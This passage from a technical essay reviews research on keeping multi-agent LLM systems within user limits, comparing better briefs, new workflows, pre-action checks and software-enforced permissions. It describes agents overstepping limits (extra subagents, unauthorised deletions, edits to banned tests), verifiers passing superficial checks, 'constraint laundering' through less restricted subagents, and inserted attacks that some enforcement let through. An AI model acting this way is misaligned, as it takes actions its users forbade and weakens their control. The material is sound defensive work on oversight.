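The evidence here points to poor judgement rather than disobedience. Anthropic describes the 50 subagents as an error in judging effort, and doesn't mention any cap that the lead agent had broken. Its warnings about Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 concern what these models do by default. In MS-Eval, the prompts advised the models on when to delegate, but the researchers didn't test whether the models would keep to a stated number of subagents. The bug report about Opus 5 suggests that the model was too obedient, since it apparently followed a ban on delegation more strictly than the user wanted. That is only one report, however,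 and it concerns a simple ban rather than a number to keep track of.

None of this shows that orchestrators reliably obey a stated cap. Anthropic warns developers that an instruction about delegation influences Claude but doesn't guarantee what it will do, and tells them to set limits in software as well.

A developer can separate the two failures by running the same tasks with and without the sentence "Start at most two subagents in total, including any that your subagents start", keeping everything else the same. The tasks should be ones on which the orchestrator normally starts four or five subagents, because a task that needs only one can't show whether a cap of two has any effect.

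Suppose the orchestrator starts more than two subagents in 18 of 20 runs without the sentence that sets the cap, and in one of 20 with it. Then it had misjudged the effort the task needed, and a clear instruction almost entirely corrected the error. If it still starts more than two in 12 of 20 runs with the sentence, it is breaking the cap, and better advice about when to delegate would not address that.

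The count has to include nested subagents, which may not appear in the main conversation. The independent Claude Code guide claudefa.st explains that each request from a subagent carries the identifiers of that subagent and the agent that started it, so a developer can reconstruct the tree. The count should also include attempts that the software rejected. If a user allows two subagents and the orchestrator tries to start a third, it has tried to break the limit even if it gets an error.

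## Choosing between a better brief, a new workflow, a check and an enforced limit

Once a developer knows which instruction the system broke and where the breach began, they can rewrite the text the agents receive, change how the work is divided and ordered, add a check on the work, or have software refuse the forbidden action. The effort required roughly increases in that order, although a short script that lists changed files may take less work than a new workflow. Rewriting the text first makes sense as long as the developer can tell when the new wording has failed.

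### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev. The first rewrote the role prompts. The new prompts gave the chief executive authority to make final decisions and end conversations, and told the test engineer to look for edge cases and not settle for superficial tests. The second repair changed the workflow, which normally goes through its phases once, so that ChatDev could go back and revise the program. The new workflow finishes only when the chief technology officer confirms that the work satisfies all the reviews, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

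The researchers tested both repairs on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a chess game to a body-mass calculator, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

| Version | Programming tasks completed, of 32 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 (25.0%) | 89.6% |
| Better role prompts | 11 (34.4%) | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 13 (40.6%) | 91.5% |

Completing five extra tasks is weak evidence that the new workflow is better. At best, it completed all eight tasks that the original had completed, plus five more. If the change made no real difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that completed each of those five tasks, and the same version would complete all five about 6% of the time.

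The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The paper's main text attributes the gain of 15.6 percentage points to an added verification step, while the appendix attributes it to the new workflow. Both descriptions fit because the new workflow repeats the work until an agent approves it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the check from that of the extra rounds. The paper also describes the smaller gain of 9.4 points in two ways, as a workflow adjustment that gave the chief executive the final say and as better role specifications. The new prompts changed several roles at once, so the gain of three tasks may have come more from the test engineer's instructions than from the chief executive's authority.

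The AG2 experiment was larger, with 200 school-level maths problems and six repetitions. The improved prompt had a clearer structure, a section for verifying the answer, and an instruction to return "None" if the problem lacked necessary data. The new workflow replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
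|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New workflow | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new workflow gave no significant gain with GPT-4 (p = 0.4), but both repairs gave significant gains with GPT-4o (p = 0.03). The better prompt did at least as well as the new workflow with both models, and it needed no extra agents. Cemri and colleagues conclude that workflow changes were more effective in both systems, based on how many failures their LLM judge labelled before and after each repair, but AG2's accuracy doesn't support that conclusion.

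These experiments measured whether the agents completed the task, not whether they kept to a user's limits. Restoring a damaged handoff worked well for limits in the experiment described earlier, but in the email experiment, restating the limit didn't always stop the deletions. If an agent breaks a limit clearly stated in its input in repeated runs, further rewriting is unlikely to be enough.

### Whether better models would make redesign unnecessary

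Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to prevent these mistakes. If they're right, a developer can't just wait for the next model and leave the workflow alone. They draw on research into organisational accidents, which suggests that a group of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. Their repairs improved results without changing the model, which is some evidence that design matters, but this can't show how a better model would have done with the original design.

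Their other comparisons suggest that the model matters too. MetaGPT had 39% fewer system-design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MetaGPT also had 60–68% fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev when both ran on GPT-4o, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Harness Effect* that successful delegation depends on the model. They ran six models in the same harness, which is the software that assembles a model's context, gives it tools and lets it delegate. LLM judges scored how well each model completed delegated tasks.

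| Model | Delegation score |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that delegation requires a minimum level of capability, and recommend switching it off for models below that level. The evidence is thin, because the evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine areas, so few can have tested delegation. The researchers also work for Writer, the company that makes both the harness and Palmyra X6. The older software they used as a baseline couldn't delegate, so the evaluation didn't compare two ways of delegating. The scores suggest that one design works much better with some models than with others, but another design might work better with the weaker models. A high score also doesn't show that the subagents obeyed any limits.

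In the other eight areas, where Ali and colleagues could compare the old software with the new, average quality rose by 0.079 for Palmyra X6 and 0.073 for Sonnet 4.6, but fell by 0.031 for Qwen 3.6. A better design may therefore help strong models more than weak ones. AG2's new workflow followed the same pattern, with gains of 0.75 points for GPT-4 and 4.58 for GPT-4o.

However, the advantage of using several agents instead of one seems to shrink as models improve. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports the same for a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the plan. On 729 tasks in business software, this system helped weaker models modestly. With a stronger model, it completed 78.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for a single agent, and cost more.

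*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) suggests that some of the reported advantage of multi-agent systems comes from extra computation. In its experiments, one agent and five multi-agent arrangements had the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did as well or better, except when it could no longer make good use of its context.

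The two sets of findings are compatible. A stronger model may need other agents less, but still benefit more from good software when it works with them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that well-organised systems of small models could outperform much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools. The orchestrator's capacity mattered more than the subagents' capacity. A developer who can afford only one strong model should therefore probably use it as the orchestrator, which also writes the briefs.

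Testing Cemri and colleagues' conjecture directly would require running the original and repaired versions of a system with both older and much newer models and counting the failures. Even without that experiment, they have a good argument about limits, because a better subagent can't knowingly obey a ban it never received. A better orchestrator might leave the ban out less often, but the developer would still need to check the briefs or enforce the ban in software.

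### How the arrangement affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, testing 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks. It kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the limits on computation. It also estimated "error amplification" for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tokens relative to one agent |
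|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 1.6 times |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task with each other | 7.8 | 3.6 times |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to each other | 5.1 | 6.2 times |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs agents that don't talk to each other | 4.4 | 3.9 times |

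It would be easy to read the 17.2 as 17 times as many wrong answers, but it estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. The increase in failed tasks was far smaller. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates was

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

Across the multi-agent arrangements, this ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as efficiency (p = 0.658). The results are consistent with an orchestrator catching subagents' errors, but they don't establish that this is why centralised systems did better than independent ones.

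An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as something that passes between connected agents, much like an infection. In its experiments, errors spread quickly through systems with a central hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. According to the model, an error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which the error passes along a connection, ρ(A) measures how strongly the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which they get rid of the error. A developer can slow the spread by removing connections or by catching more errors.

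The two findings can both be true. An orchestrator that reads every report can catch one subagent's mistake before others rely on it. But if the orchestrator leaves the ban on changing tests out of every brief, all its subagents start without the ban. Reporting to the orchestrator doesn't protect against this unless something compares the briefs with the user's request.

The best arrangement depends on the task. On a financial analysis benchmark, centralised systems scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, centralised systems scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. The centralised system assigned finding the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting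 to different agents, although the first two steps didn't need separate agents.

On the software bugs in SWE-bench, single agents scored 52.2% and the multi-agent arrangements scored between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each model attempted only 20 bugs per arrangement, so the smaller differences could be chance. An agent usually has to find the cause of a login bug before it can write the fix, so extra agents may not help much.

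Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because they calculate it from two estimated effects, one of which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Their data also include exceptions. On a set of office tasks, single agents already scored 62.9%, but decentralised agents scored 66.4%. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones will pass 45% on many more tasks.

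A new workflow isn't worth using if the agents take more rounds without completing more tasks, or if a single agent does equally well. The developer should compare the workflow with a single agent before adding another role.

### Checks before and after an action

A check is only useful if it tests what the user cares about. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifying agents in their traces did little more than check whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when the agents' prompts asked for thorough checks. One of ChatDev's chess programs passed such a review with bugs that made it unusable, because the review hadn't tested it against the rules of chess. The researchers recommend testing both small parts of the work and the overall objective, throughout the run and not only at the end.

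In the login example, testing the finished patch can show whether users can log in, but it can't undo a subagent's breach of the ban on changing tests. Limits on what an agent may do, such as this ban, need to be checked before the agent acts.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) builds a proposed design for controlling agents around this distinction. Each rule has a stated source, a condition that software can test, a point where it is tested, and a response if the agent breaks it. The software tests absolute rules before or during an action. For rules such as a spending target, it may test the total after an action and slow down later actions. If a person has to decide, the software pauses the action and blocks it if no answer comes in time.

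Besanson tested the design in a simulated purchasing system where orders above €50,000 needed approval. The test had 50 runs of 1,000 orders each.

| Control | Large orders placed without approval, per run |
|---|---|
| Review after the purchase | 26.8 |
| Filter on the agent's visible output | 19.4 |
| Fixed rule before the purchase | 0 |
| General policy software before the purchase | 0 |
| SARC | 0 |

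The simulation shows the advantage of checking before a purchase, but it doesn't show that SARC stops large orders better than a simple rule does. SARC reduced breaches of a spending target by 89.5% compared with the general policy software, but Besanson attributes this to an instruction to slow later purchases and says that other software with the same instruction should do about as well.

The zeros also assume that the software never makes a mistake. When Besanson assumed that the rule missed 10% of violations and that enforcement failed 5% of the time, SARC let through 3.66 large orders per run. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure:

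26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9

The simulation therefore mostly shows the consequences of its assumptions. It says little about how often a real check would fail.

Besanson also advises against using another language model for a check that has to be reliable, because its answers can vary just as the checked agent's can. A script can compare a file's path with src/auth and give the same answer every time. A language model is still useful for questions a script can't answer, such as whether a patch is needlessly complicated.

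A faulty check may go unnoticed, because a run with a missed breach looks the same as a run with no breach. To test the check, a developer can insert known breaches, such as a patch with one altered test, and count how many it catches. They should also include some harmless patches, since a check that rejects everything would catch every breach.

### How software can narrow a subagent's permissions

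An enforced limit doesn't depend on the brief. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that software outside the model calculate each subagent's permissions from those of its parent and those of its role:

subagent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ role's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, so the subagent gets only the permissions that appear in both. In Muruaga's design, the permissions cover types of action, files and other resources, and classes of data. The software also keeps a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending it outside the organisation. A subagent inherits every forbidden combination from its parent, and its role can add more.

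Suppose the developer has a standard programmer role with broad permissions. For the login bug, the calculation might look like this:

| Action | Orchestrator's permissions | Programmer role's permissions | Subagent's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All code and the server logs | All code | All code |
| Edit | Files under src/auth, except tests | All code, including tests | Files under src/auth, except tests |
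| Run | Existing tests | Existing tests and package installers | Existing tests |
| Start agents | Yes, at most two | No | No |
| Approve the final patch | No | No | No |

If the orchestrator leaves the ban on changing tests out of the brief, the subagent may try to change one, but the software will block the change. The brief should still state the ban, because otherwise the subagent may waste effort on a fix it isn't allowed to make or look for a way around the block. Besanson makes the same point about planning, where an agent that knows the rules makes fewer forbidden attempts but may still break them.

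In the final row of the table, only the reviewer may approve the patch, so the orchestrator doesn't have that permission. If the orchestrator starts the reviewer, the reviewer can't have it either, because a subagent never gets more permissions than its parent. The reviewer's authority therefore has to come directly from the user or developer. Muruaga's design includes an approval service outside the agents' control, which could accept approvals only from the reviewer. Each approval works once and only for the exact action approved, so approval of an early draft wouldn't cover a later patch.

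An effort limit also needs more than an overlap. Muruaga's software counts whatever a parent agent has already used against its subagent's budget. That budget limits computing cost and levels of delegation, but not the total number of subagents, so the developer would still need the shared counter described in the previous section to enforce the cap of two.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows as work passes down a chain of delegation, because the overlap of two sets can't be larger than either one and the remaining budget can't increase. But the set can stay the same size, so the limit protects nothing if the developer gives the orchestrator and every role access to everything, even though the proof still holds.

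### Tests of enforced permissions

Muruaga tested the software on 99 scripted chains of delegation with two to eight steps. It allowed the action in 23 and refused it in 76, as its designer intended. These tests did not measure whether orchestrators in ordinary use lose fewer limits with the software.

Other tests examined attacks on agents, with no chain of delegation. Muruaga inserted a harmful action into 609 runs, as if an attacker had taken control of the model. The software stopped every attempt to send data or money to an attacker. It reduced the success rate of attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to alter things, such as calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

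On a different benchmark, 60.4% of directly harmful attacks still succeeded with enforcement. Each of these attacks needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. A subagent that makes an unnecessary edit inside src/auth would get past the software in the same way.

Enforcement also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The software took less than a millisecond to decide, so the main drawbacks are the lost tasks and the work of writing the rules. Rules can also have gaps. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the list, data theft in one benchmark succeeded 39.9% of the time, up from zero.

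Besanson proposes the same overlap of permissions, along with rules that pass from an agent to its subagents. One aim is to prevent "constraint laundering", in which an agent that may not do something gets a less restricted agent to do it. If a subagent lacks the information needed to test a rule, the software tests it at the nearest level above that has it. For example, a subagent may have no record of how many agents the orchestrator has started, so the software has to apply a cap on that number at the orchestrator's level. The proposal also requires tools to stay within the narrowed permissions, because a tool with its own broad login could otherwise bypass them. Besanson's purchasing simulation had no delegation, so it didn't test any of this.

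A developer can see some enforcement failures in the log of refused actions. Many refusals of legitimate work mean the permissions are too narrow. Repeated attempts at the same forbidden action suggest that the brief omits the limit or gives the subagent no alternative. Unwanted actions that the permissions allow won't appear in this log, so someone still has to read the changes.

### Limits that permissions can't express

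The main objection to enforced limits is that users often care about things that can't be written as permissions, such as "fix only what is needed." A necessary edit and an unnecessary one may change the same file with the same tool, so software that checks only the file and the type of action can't distinguish them. Muruaga accepts this and says the design doesn't determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

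In a partial reply, Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can list every operation an agent might need, and that restricting the resources it can reach is more practical. For example, a developer can't define every necessary edit in advance, but can confine all edits to src/auth. The subagent may still rewrite more of that folder than it should, but it can't edit the rest of the website.

Muruaga responds by having the user or developer state the task's purpose before the run. The statement lists the expected actions and resources and anything off limits, and the software refuses actions that don't fit. This caused much of the fall in successful deletions and alterations. But in 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task. In 12 of those, an agent created a calendar event. The method is weakest at separating needed actions from unneeded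 ones of the same type, which "fix only what is needed" requires.

A third option is to use a measurable warning sign. For example, the software could pause any patch that changes more than 50 lines and ask the user to approve it. Line count is only a rough measure of unnecessary changes, so some large but necessary fixes would need approval and some small unnecessary changes would get through. Still, the user would see the patches most likely to exceed the request. For smaller patches, the developer has to rely on a clear brief and a reviewer who knows what the user asked for.

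### Matching the remedy to the instruction

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of instruction. Researchers have directly measured the effect of repairs to requirements, but on small sets of tasks with older models. The case for enforcing boundaries rests on handoff experiments, attack tests and the logic of overlapping permissions. For role and effort limits, the case rests mainly on how the software works, since none of the experiments here compared remedies for either.

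| Kind | Login example | Remedy to favour | Sign that it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Fix the login bug | A complete brief and a test of the result, then a new workflow if those fail | The patch passes the test but some users still can't log in |
| Boundary | Edit only src/auth and change no tests | Permissions enforced by software, with the same limits in the brief | The software refuses legitimate work, or the agent makes unwanted edits that the permissions allow |
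| Role limit | Only the reviewer approves the final patch | Software that accepts the reviewer's approval only for that exact patch | The reviewer approves a patch that breaks another limit |
| Effort limit | Start at most two subagents | A counter in software, with advice in the prompt on when to delegate | The orchestrator keeps trying to start a third, or leaves the work unfinished |
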